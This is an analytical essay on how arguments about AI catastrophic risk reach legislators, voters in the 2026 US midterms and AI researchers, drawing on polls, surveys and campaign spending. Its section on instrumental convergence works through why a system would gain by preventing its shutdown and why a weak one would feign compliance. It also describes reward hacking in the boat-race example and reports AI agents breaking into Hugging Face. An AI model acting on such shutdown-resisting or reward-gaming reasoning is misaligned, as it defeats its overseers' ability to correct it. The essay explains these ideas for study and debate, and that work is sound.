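A signature does not reliably show that a politician understands the issue and cares about it, although ControlAI treats it as a sign of both. The politician may understand the argument, but may also sign out of trust in the scientists who have signed, a wish for stricter rules for technology companies in general, or awkwardness about refusing in person. García Martínez herself warns that politicians are polite and that their compliments mean little, which is why she looks for signatures and introductions instead.

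Her accounts give some idea of what politicians misunderstand. One politician assured her that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. Others assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against people. Many were surprised that nobody programs a model to deceive its users or resist shutdown. She corrects such ideas in the meeting, but she also advises briefers to leave politicians with short lines they can repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built". A politician can repeat that line convincingly without being able to explain why being grown makes AI dangerous.

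Supporters' later statements are more informative than their signatures. In an article for the defence think tank RUSI, the former defence secretary Des Browne (2026) compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons and argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. Hunt explains that each company feels it must speed up because its competitors are doing the same. Both arguments are mainly about why companies or countries would need an agreement, a familiar subject for politicians. Readers can follow them without knowing why a system's goals might differ from the ones its developers intended.

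Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads ControlAI's campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with safeguards, and serious investment in British AI. These aims are compatible, but the second is not part of ControlAI's case, and other supporters might oppose it. Such differences don't show up in a count of signatures and become apparent only when somebody has to write a law.

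There seems to be no independent study of how well legislators anywhere understand the case for existential risk. The nearest large experiment measured their interest rather than their understanding. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email 7,355 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and others contained neither. Stories and expert information were about equally effective at getting legislators to look at the material offered.

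Politicians might refuse to take a test, but researchers could score their speeches instead. Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, contains every speech from the two Lords debates of January 2026. Researchers could score each one for the four steps of the argument about loss of control, as they could with survey answers from the public, and then compare peers whom ControlAI had briefed with peers it had not.

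## When public worry becomes political pressure

A legislator who understands the case for AI risk still has to win the next election, usually on other issues. At the end of September 2026, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered American voters about superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. Congress had still passed no law regulating the development of such systems when Americans elected a new Congress five weeks later.

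### Why a majority can lose

An issue's salience, or how much voters care about it compared with other issues, matters more to politicians than the opinions people give when a pollster asks, because each voter has only one vote to cast on all of a candidate's positions. A man who wants strict rules for AI but cares more about his rent will vote for the candidate who promises cheaper housing, whatever she thinks about AI.

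Suppose that 300,000 people vote in a district and 210,000 of them want stricter AI rules, but only 3,000 of those supporters would change their vote over the issue. An industry group threatens to spend enough on advertising to move 4,000 votes against the representative if she backs the rules. She would then lose a net 1,000 votes by siding with a 70% majority. If 5,000 supporters would change their vote over the issue, she would gain a net 1,000, even if the majority stayed at 70%.

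This gap between opinion and salience also exists in Europe. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). They ranked AI below war and unemployment, though about 57% were concerned about what it would do to jobs and 60% about what it would do to relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues think most people see AI as one of several pressures that make life less secure. If so, the rankings somewhat understate its importance, since someone who fears losing their job to AI may answer "unemployment".

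### Where AI ranked in 2026

Pollsters used different questions to measure how AI ranked as an issue before and after the midterm elections for Congress on 3 November 2026. In April, senior congressional staff said which issues they expected to matter most to voters (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked voters to name the one issue they most wanted candidates to talk about. Reuters and Ipsos asked for a single top issue in the last five days of the campaign (*Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections*, 2026). After the election, the Democratic-leaning pollster Navigator Research asked 3,000 people who had voted to pick their top five issues (Xu, Tang and Smedley, *The Receipts*, 2026).

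| Who answered, and how | Cost of living | AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional staff, voters' top three issues (Punchbowl News) | 93% | 6% |
| Registered voters, one issue in their own words (Pew Research Center) | 15% | under 4% |
| Registered voters, single top issue (*Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections*) | 48% | at most 13% |
| People who voted, top five issues (Xu and colleagues) | 60% | at most 30% |

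The last two figures for AI are upper limits. In the Reuters poll, the cost of living, democratic norms and immigration made up 87% of the answers, leaving 13% for all other issues, including AI. Among the voters Navigator surveyed, AI was not among the top six issues, and the sixth scored 30%.

The staff survey may matter most, because legislators act on what they believe about voters. A representative whose advisers think few people will base their vote on AI has little reason to oppose AI companies.

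The Reuters poll also shows how easily a question can make an issue look salient. When asked separately about limiting data centre construction, 42% of registered voters called it "very important" or the most important issue, and 38% said the same about keeping transgender women and girls out of women's sports. Yet only 13% of the people who voted told Navigator that transgender issues were an important reason for their choice.

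Voters' rankings of issues can change fast. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports that the share of voters who called threats to democracy their top issue rose from 18% in June to 28% in July, while the share who named the economy fell from 38% to 27%. AI's low rank in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of where it will rank in 2028.

### Kingdon's policy window

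Even a salient issue may not produce a law. The political scientist John Kingdon studied why governments take up some problems and neglect others that are just as serious. In the late 1970s he conducted 247 interviews with people involved in health and transport policy in Washington. He argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that three things have to coincide for a government to take up a problem.

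- People see a condition as a problem that the government ought to fix. Many bad conditions never get that far.
- Somebody has already worked out a proposal, since officials rarely have time to design one during a crisis.
- The politics are favourable, for instance because an election has just changed who is in charge.

Problems, policy proposals and political conditions usually develop separately, on different timetables. Kingdon used the term "policy window" for the moment when they come together. The window seldom stays open for long, so the people who benefit are often those who have spent years preparing a proposal and waiting for a problem to attach it to.

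OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. By September, Republicans and Democrats were proposing ideas amid concern that developers could lose control of their most advanced models (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). There were bills for a kill switch and for a ban on superintelligence. But the AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had asked for help building the means to slow AI down, which implies that nobody had them yet. The politics were also unfavourable because the White House saw AI as a race against China.

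All three conditions were in place for local limits on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Residents could point to noise and electricity bills. Towns could copy their neighbours' rules, since more than 500 places had approved moratoriums or bans before the midterms, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). In dozens of places, the question was on the ballot.

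Kingdon's account is more useful for describing a law after it passes than for predicting one. If Congress had passed the kill switch bill in August, anyone could have said that the break-in opened a policy window. The account is useful here because it helps show what was missing.

### What 56% of voters meant

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC News exit poll (a survey of people who have just voted) in which 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Many reports of the election quoted the combined figure of 56%. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also says that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. This may not be independent confirmation, because American networks often share the cost of one exit poll.

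Voters rated each issue separately, so the same person could count towards several figures, and the 56% for data centres does not show where that issue ranked. Hot Air's *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026) relays a finding that 74% of voters called the war with Iran a crucial or major factor. CBS News (2026) reports that majorities of women, Latinos and young voters called the cost of living crucial, more than twice the 23% who said the same of data centres.

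News outlets also described the question differently. Nazzaro and Frazin say it was about data centres, while Truthout and others say it was about "data centers and AI". Under either wording, a voter who had never heard of superintelligence could truthfully answer "crucial".

### The ballot measures

In some places, people voted directly on data centres. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 local measures, of which the industry lost 40. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. Another tracker listed 33 restrictions as passed or ahead on election night and about a dozen as still uncounted, for a total of around 45. The measures ranged from outright bans to non-binding votes.

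Many results were lopsided. Truthout reports that 77% of voters in Edgewater, Florida, and 82% in Alhambra, California, approved a ban. More than half the measures were in Ohio, where 11 municipalities banned data centres and seven more restricted them. Each ban was local, although Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) refers to "the outright ban on data center construction in Ohio", which sounds statewide.

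A measure is most likely to reach the ballot where residents have already organised against a project, so 40 out of 41 overstates how likely a typical town is to vote the same way, though perhaps not by much. Talking Points Memo reports that in August 65% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, and in the NBC exit poll 76% did.

### AI or electricity bills

The best evidence on motives comes from that August survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults. People could explain their opposition in their own words.

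| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment, such as the use of water | 28% |
| Noise and other harm to the quality of life | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or of the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

The three local reasons add up to 53%, four times the 13% who cited distrust of AI. That 13% includes people who simply dislike the companies, so the share who fear the technology is smaller. The respondent quoted for this group wanted AI "better regulated" and "proven safe" before any massive deployment. That is closer to the argument about AI risk than a complaint about noise is, but it doesn't mention loss of control.

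The timing also suggests that local costs mattered to voters first. In November 2025, months before AI agents made news by breaking into companies, Georgia voted two Republicans off the commission that regulates electricity prices. Broadband Breakfast's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reports that Georgia Power's charges had gone up six times in two years, to about $175 a month for a typical household. One voter from an Atlanta suburb said more affordable pricing was "the main thing".

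Opposition to data centers then rose from 49% in an Annenberg poll early in 2026 to 61% that summer, according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. If both figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring and summer surveys, the share of Americans who expected AI to harm the country fell from 42% to 39% over the same months, so growing fear of AI is unlikely to explain the increased opposition.

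However, CBS News found that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that these voters opposed a data centre in their community, while those who expect AI to help society were more open to one. Fear of AI may be making people oppose the buildings. But a noisy data centre could also have turned people against AI, or they could dislike both because they distrust large companies in general.

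Voters may also be expressing broader worries about AI in the only way they can. Ohioans could vote on a data centre but not on superintelligence, and Nazzaro and Frazin call data centres one of the few tangible signs of AI development. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told them that data centres represent rising energy prices and people's fear of losing their jobs to AI. As an advocate, he has an interest in that interpretation. People who fear that AI might take over may also tell pollsters they are worried about water, because that sounds more practical and invites less argument.

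An experiment could separate these motives. Researchers would describe a building with the same noise, water use and effect on bills to two randomly chosen groups, but tell one group that it will train AI and the other that it will store bank records. The difference between the groups would measure how much AI adds to opposition.

### A referendum on AI, or on Trump

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and some observers attributed much of the victory to voters' views on AI. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on President Trump.

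The strongest support for this view comes from Ohio, where Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, unseated the Republican senator Jon Husted. Brown's advertisements called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". Before the result was known, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee said in an internal memo that data centres were hurting Husted more than anything else in the race. That timing makes the memo more useful than explanations offered afterwards. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium and defeated Governor Greg Abbott, who a year earlier had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development".

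A national survey described in Talking Points Memo found that, among people who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opponents still leaned towards the Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic traits. But Trump had loudly backed data centres, so people who disliked him for other reasons may have turned against data centres too.

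Other results suggest that the election was not a referendum on AI. Most Republicans whom CBS News interviewed opposed a data centre near them but still voted Republican. Abbott had stopped issuing new permits by the time of the election but still lost, though Hinojosa told voters that his pause existed in name only. In the Reuters poll, 48% of people who had voted or planned to said their vote was against Trump, and 25% said it was for him.

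NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that a poll by the climate campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas. Voters surveyed by Navigator saw Democrats as more focused than Republicans on health care by 21 points and on the cost of living by 20, but by only 9 to 12 points on jobs, corruption and Social Security. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but data centres seem to have been one of the Democrats' stronger issues, about level with health care and the cost of living.

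The local measures were a clear verdict on data centres in people's own towns. Petrol prices were at a record for an election day and the war was unpopular, so the congressional result would probably have been much the same without AI, although data centres could have decided a close race such as Ohio's. We can't tell from either vote whether Americans want companies to stop building more capable systems. The 58% in Bryson Gillette's poll is better evidence on that question, and it measures only opinion.

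### The money on each side

Two rival groups spent heavily to influence AI policy in Congress, and people in the AI industry helped to fund both. Each is built around super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. It wants one set of national rules, which in practice would stop states from enforcing their own. Public First formed some months later to oppose it, and wants more disclosure from companies, limits on chip exports, and freedom for states to pass their own laws.

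Most of the figures below come from Federal Election Commission filings analysed by the news site The Intercept and summarised by HR NEWS (2026). Results of the primaries, in which a party's voters choose its candidate, come from CNBC.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, $25 million; Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $12.5 million each in 2025 | Anthropic, reportedly $20 million; its chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million |
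| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8.2 million against him | $13.2 million for him |
| Candidates backed in primaries | 25 of 28 had won, one had lost and two were still waiting | All had won except Bores, in 11 races |
| Spent on the general election by 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |

Some of the larger reported sums are the groups' own claims. Leading the Future says its network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's filing shows $50.3 million. The network also includes a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Anthropic's money also went to a nonprofit, on the condition that it not be spent on elections.

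The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, about 42% of it on a single Manhattan seat. Bores, who ran for that seat, had written New York's RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety, and Leading the Future made him its first target. He lost to Micah Lasher by about four points, even though his side spent more. Lasher also had the governor's endorsement and another $10 million from a group backed by Michael Bloomberg, so the result is weak evidence about the power of AI money.

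The spending may even have helped the other side's cause. Bores told The Intercept that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He lost his race, which gives him a motive to see it that way, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also concluded in June that the industry's money had made AI more visible to voters. In Kingdon's terms, the group drew attention to a policy window it was trying to keep shut.

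The win records are less impressive than they look, because a group can keep its record high by backing favourites. A victory also doesn't show what voters think of AI if the advertisements never mention it. According to Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms*, many of the advertisements were about immigration, public safety and the cost of living. The group wants politicians to fear its next advertisement, and it doesn't need voters to agree with it about AI to achieve that.

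After the primaries, both networks pulled back. Leading the Future still had $34 million in the bank in late October, and only 31% of its general-election spending went to competitive races. The Intercept attributes the retreat to public hostility to data centres and AI. If that is right, the industry responded to public opinion before Congress did.

Companies also lobby legislators directly, which attracts less attention than an election. The campaign group Issue One counted $50.9 million in lobbying spending by OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia, according to Gadget Review. That is slightly more than the two networks together spent on all the primaries.

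In Britain the law limits what parties can spend on campaigns, so access to ministers matters more. Government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations and briefly state the purpose of each. The lists don't separate industry from other visitors, so anyone calculating the ratio of industry meetings to others has to decide how to classify a trade association or a university institute funded by a technology company. That choice can change the result considerably. The lists also leave out most meetings with ministers' political advisers, so even a careful count would miss part of the industry's access.

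### After the vote

The day after the midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* notes that she sits on two relevant subcommittees but leads neither. One man replied that he had terminal lung cancer and that research using AI might save his life. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed 50% public ownership of American AI companies and 20 years in prison for anyone who develops superintelligence.

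The new Democratic majority does not take office until January 2027, so it could pass nothing in 2026. After that, the president can veto its bills. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a ban that Trump opposed would almost certainly need Republican votes.

Trump has responded differently to complaints about electricity and complaints about the pace of AI development. He made concessions on electricity before the election. The White House asked technology companies, utilities and governors to sign a "ratepayer protection pledge", and Trump ordered data centres to pay energy dividends to the communities around them. On the pace of AI development, he accepted the companies' promise to police themselves, and days after the election he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad. He evidently thought voters were angry about their bills, as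 most of the polling also suggests.

The local votes may not slow AI development much either, because a company can train the same model in a data centre elsewhere. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American data centre capacity due to open by 2030, so a moratorium there would hurt the industry more than any town's ban. But analysts cited by Free Press Journal expect tighter regulation to be more common than broad bans, and think projects might move to other states.

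## How the ideas reach AI researchers and engineers

Legislators may need years to pass a law on superintelligence, but the people who build AI systems can change how they work at any time. An engineer can add a safety test, refuse to give a system access it doesn't need, or move into research on control. Engineers are less likely to take these steps if they haven't heard the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous, and many people with long experience of AI barely know it.

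### What technical training leaves out

Machine learning students learn to pick a measure of error, collect examples and adjust a model until the error falls. They can do this well for a whole career without asking what a system would do if someone tried to correct it, because a spam filter can't resist correction. The question only matters for systems that plan and act, and until recently few engineers worked on those.

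Researchers also specialise. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who points out that most AI researchers are experts in one branch of the subject, such as computer vision. He compares them with software developers, who are not automatically experts in security. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.)

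Field also borrows the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between engineering and philosophical approaches. People who take the engineering approach start from failures in existing systems and expect some to get worse, while those who take the philosophical approach start from very advanced systems and accept thought experiments about things no current system can do. Much of the case for existential risk came from the philosophical side, in books and on forums that engineers had no professional reason to read.

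### Instrumental convergence

One step in the argument about loss of control is that intelligent agents tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their main goals are. The technical name for this tendency is instrumental convergence. The subgoals are "instrumental" because they help agents reach other goals, and agents with different main goals "converge" on them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described the idea in 2008, and Nick Bostrom later named it.

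Suppose a system achieves one unit of its goal each day it runs. Its operators plan to switch it off after 10 days, but it could otherwise run for 100. Preventing the shutdown would take two days away from work on its goal. The system achieves 10 units if it complies and 98 if it prevents the shutdown. These totals are the same whether the units are parcels delivered or theorems proved, so the system achieves more by preventing the shutdown even if nobody gave it a wish to survive.

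The attempt might fail. If the operators then switch the system off at once, with nothing achieved, trying is worth it on average only when

chance of success × 98 > 10

or when the chance is above about 10%. A weak system would therefore comply, and its good behaviour would tell the operators little about what a stronger one would do.

The example assumes that the system plans ahead, values future units as much as present ones and has no goal that favours obeying its operators. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general version, in which most goals in a broad class of mathematical problems make it optimal to keep options open. But the proof is about perfectly optimal behaviour, and Turner has since warned against treating it as evidence about the systems that companies train. An engineer can understand instrumental convergence and still doubt that it applies to a chatbot.

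### Field's 111 experts

Field wanted to know whether AI experts who dismiss catastrophic risk have considered the arguments or never encountered them. He surveyed 111 people who had published a paper, taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in the field for at least a year. Most agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (78% in the abstract, 77% in the body of the paper), but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence.

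The second figure counts only the 21% who, according to the detailed results, knew the term well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. Field also asked about ordinary machine-learning terms.

| Term | What it means | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
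| Scalable oversight | How to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different main goals lead to the same subgoals | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Logistic regression | A standard method of sorting things into categories | 2% |
| Markov random fields | A way to model how many variables depend on one another | 41% |
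| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model that makes the fewest errors on its training examples | 43% |

The 43% in the last row is a reason not to equate knowing a term with knowing the idea. Most people who train models do something close to empirical risk minimization, so many respondents must have known the practice without the name. The same may be true of instrumental convergence, since 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Similarly, more Americans recognised that chatbots make things up than knew the word "hallucination".

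Field found that opinions fell into two clusters. People in the first, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool", tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. People in the second cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expected self-preservation drives, wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe and knew more of the safety terms than those in the first.

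Field identified these clusters of statements by checking which answers were correlated. He did not sort people into two camps, and many respondents may hold views from both clusters. At least 20% of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such risks are overstated, because 77% agreed with the first statement and 43% with the second.

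Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement. His data support this only modestly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23²). Among people who knew the term, 29% thought future AI would be a tool without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 23 of the 111 people surveyed (21%) knew the term, so the 12-point difference amounts to about three people in that group.

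The sample has other problems. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. People already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. His occupation percentages fit a total of 86 people, which would mean 57 academics, 14 people from industry and only 8 safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. They knew the vocabulary and were more worried, so a few people could account for much of the weak correlation.

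Field also tested whether reading changes experts' minds. He randomly assigned each respondent to read one of four passages: a summary of the case by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; an older warning by the programmer Bill Joy; a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner; or a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance.

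That is weak evidence that experts resist persuasion. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. If Field had compared two groups' final answers, a difference smaller than about 0.7 points on his five-point scale could have been noise. The extinction headlines in the Zurich experiments shifted people's views by less than half that much, and detecting the shift took thousands of participants.

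### Three per cent and ten per cent

Two much larger surveys from 2024 seem to contradict each other. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) report that only 3% of researchers rank existential risk as their top worry, and they present this as a correction to the public debate. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reports that the median researcher sees a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad. It collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

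| | O’Donovan and colleagues | AI Impacts, as Portfolio reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | June and July 2024 | December 2024 |
| Invitations | 99,516 authors of AI papers on a preprint website | 19,874 email addresses of authors at six leading conferences and journals |
| Response | 7.6% started the survey | 10% responded |
| Answers analysed | 4,260, or 4.3% of those invited | 1,580, or 8% of those invited |
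| Question | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | How likely advances in AI are to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment |
| Result | 3.4% named existential risk | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

The same person could contribute to both results. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe this century, and is certain that fake videos are already distorting elections, may well write "misinformation" when asked to name only one worry. UCL measured which worries come to mind first, while AI Impacts measured how likely people think an outcome is once someone has described it to them.

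Other answers to the AI Impacts survey support this explanation. Asked about various scenarios over the next thirty years, 83% of respondents said that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of powerful AI with the wrong goals. In the UCL survey, malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) all ranked above existential risk. Researchers in both surveys therefore worried more about what people will do with AI than about losing control of it, but 46% is far too many to call loss of control a fringe concern.

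The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. They coded 3,718 written responses by hand into 51 categories, giving each response up to three codes. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12% if no answer fell into more than one of them. Some of those people had lesser problems in mind, but a permanent loss of human control counts as existential risk even if nobody dies. In Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's main coder acknowledges that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because more people mentioned control or alignment.

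The wording of the AI Impacts question matters too. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives three versions, and each respondent saw one at random. The general version asked about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second limited the cause to people's inability to control AI systems, and the third asked only about the next 100 years. In 2023 the general version had a median of 5% and, as Kestin and Soares note, a mean of 16.2%. The control version had a median of 10%, although it covers fewer ways for things to go wrong. Different people answered each version, but the higher median for a narrower question shows how rough these numbers are. AI Impacts calls the predictions inconsistent and unreliable, and warns that respondents may have had outcomes other than literal extinction in mind.

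O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for a probability at all. They argue that this treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. AI Impacts replies that people had long claimed nobody working in AI was worried, and that even rough guesses can disprove that claim.

Each side also criticises who answered the other's survey or how they were recruited. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports doubts about the 2023 AI Impacts survey, including about its links with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on existential risk. AI Impacts answers that it wrote to every author it could reach, did not mention risk in the invitation and paid people about $50 to take part. In 2023, 15% responded, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so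 few can have left in protest at the extinction questions. AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4%, but that counts only the answers UCL analysed. A fairer comparison is 7.6% for UCL with 15% for AI Impacts in 2023, or 10% in its latest round.

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked people how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, which bears directly on Field's theory. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else, and those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for scepticism, people who had thought little about it should have given much lower answers.

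The two large surveys give little evidence of opinion after the summer of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, describes an online survey that Cybernews ran in October 2026. Nearly 40% of 103 researchers wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and about 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping. This may be the same poll with another answer added to the total. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of 9 or 10 percentage points.

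### Turning a worry into a research problem

Researchers read papers that help them write their own. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, and five co-authors published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which restated the worry about misaligned goals as problems they could write papers about. Its running example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, or cover up a mess because it was rewarded for seeing no mess. It might try something dangerous while learning, or behave badly in a building unlike the one it trained in. Its owner would also have too little time to check everything it did.

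Each of these became a problem that a doctoral student could work on with existing software. The paper said that people could discuss such accidents without invoking extreme scenarios. That made it easy for sceptics to join in, but a reader could understand all five problems without learning why anyone connected them with extinction.

Later that year OpenAI published a memorable example of the second problem, which researchers call reward hacking. It had trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, assuming it would earn them by finishing the race. Instead, the boat circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets as they reappeared, while it caught fire and crashed into other boats. The clip shows engineers a system following the goal it was given instead of the one its designers intended, but it doesn't show the system resisting correction, which is the more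 contested step.

Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, also spread ideas. Once a benchmark measures a risk, people compete to improve their scores on it, including people who aren't worried about that risk. But a benchmark can fail to measure what it was designed to measure. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise because models become generally more capable, so a company can report progress on safety without doing any extra work on it.

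Conferences added workshops on safety, where researchers can present early work to people outside their usual circle. In 2020 NeurIPS also required authors to write a statement about the wider effects of their work, which it replaced with a checklist a year later. Such measures already had some support. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, a majority thought that researchers should assess possible harms before publishing and that safety research deserved priority. By the end of 2024, 72% of AI Impacts respondents wanted more safety research.

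At the leading companies, rules have made testing part of some people's jobs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a framework in 2023 or 2024 that calls for tests of dangerous abilities and stronger safeguards when a model passes a threshold. Each company wrote its own framework and can change it. An engineer who has to find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack or evade monitoring can learn a good deal about how systems fail, but she may learn only how to complete the test.

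### Textbooks, courses and fellowships

The most widely used AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, introduces students to the argument early. The fourth edition (2020) criticises what it calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective, arguing that they can't specify the objective correctly. Russell and Norvig count more than 1,500 universities that have used the book. But a student can take several courses on deep learning without opening it, and courses devoted to AI safety are usually optional, so they attract people who are already curious.

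Outside universities, three programmes handle much of the training, each for a different stage of a career.

- **BlueDot Impact**, a London non-profit, runs short online courses in which small groups discuss readings with a facilitator. Several thousand people have taken part.
- **ARENA**, also in London, teaches programmers the practical skills of safety research over about five weeks. They build a language model, examine its inner workings and design tests for dangerous behaviour.
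- **MATS**, based in Berkeley, pairs promising researchers with experienced mentors for a research project of about three months.

AI safety training programs publish more about what participants did afterwards than about what they learned. BlueDot reported in 2024 that 5% of the participants in its 2022 alignment course were working on AI safety when they started, and that 37% were about two years later. In a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its early cohorts, nearly four in five respondents were working on alignment, either in a job or independently.

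These figures don't show how many people would have moved into the field anyway. People apply to such programmes because they want to work on AI safety, and the number of jobs grew quickly over the same period. If 30% of similar people who never took BlueDot's course had also found work in the field, the course would account for about 7 of the 37 percentage points. Alumni who have left the field may also be less likely to answer a survey.

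ARENA asks participants to rate their own skills before and after the programme. Like the Harvard survey, which found that people became more confident, this doesn't test what they understood. No published study seems to have tested learning in any of these programmes against a comparison group. MATS could run one at little cost, because it turns away far more people than it accepts. It could give all applicants near the cut-off the same written problem a year later and compare those who just got in with those who just missed.

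### Whether good technical ideas spread unaided

Some policy advocates argue that technical safety ideas need little promotion. Inventors publicise their own work to get credit, and their peers read it to keep up. Engineers and executives also prefer systems that follow instructions. On this view the hard part is discovering a technique, because companies will adopt one that works and is affordable. Policy ideas are different because somebody usually loses from them and pays lobbyists to stop them.

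The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback supports the claim. In 2017 Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind were looking for a way to teach a system goals that nobody can write down. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked them which was closer to what they wanted. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons. OpenAI later used the method to make language models follow instructions, and it became a standard part of building chatbots without anyone having to campaign for it.

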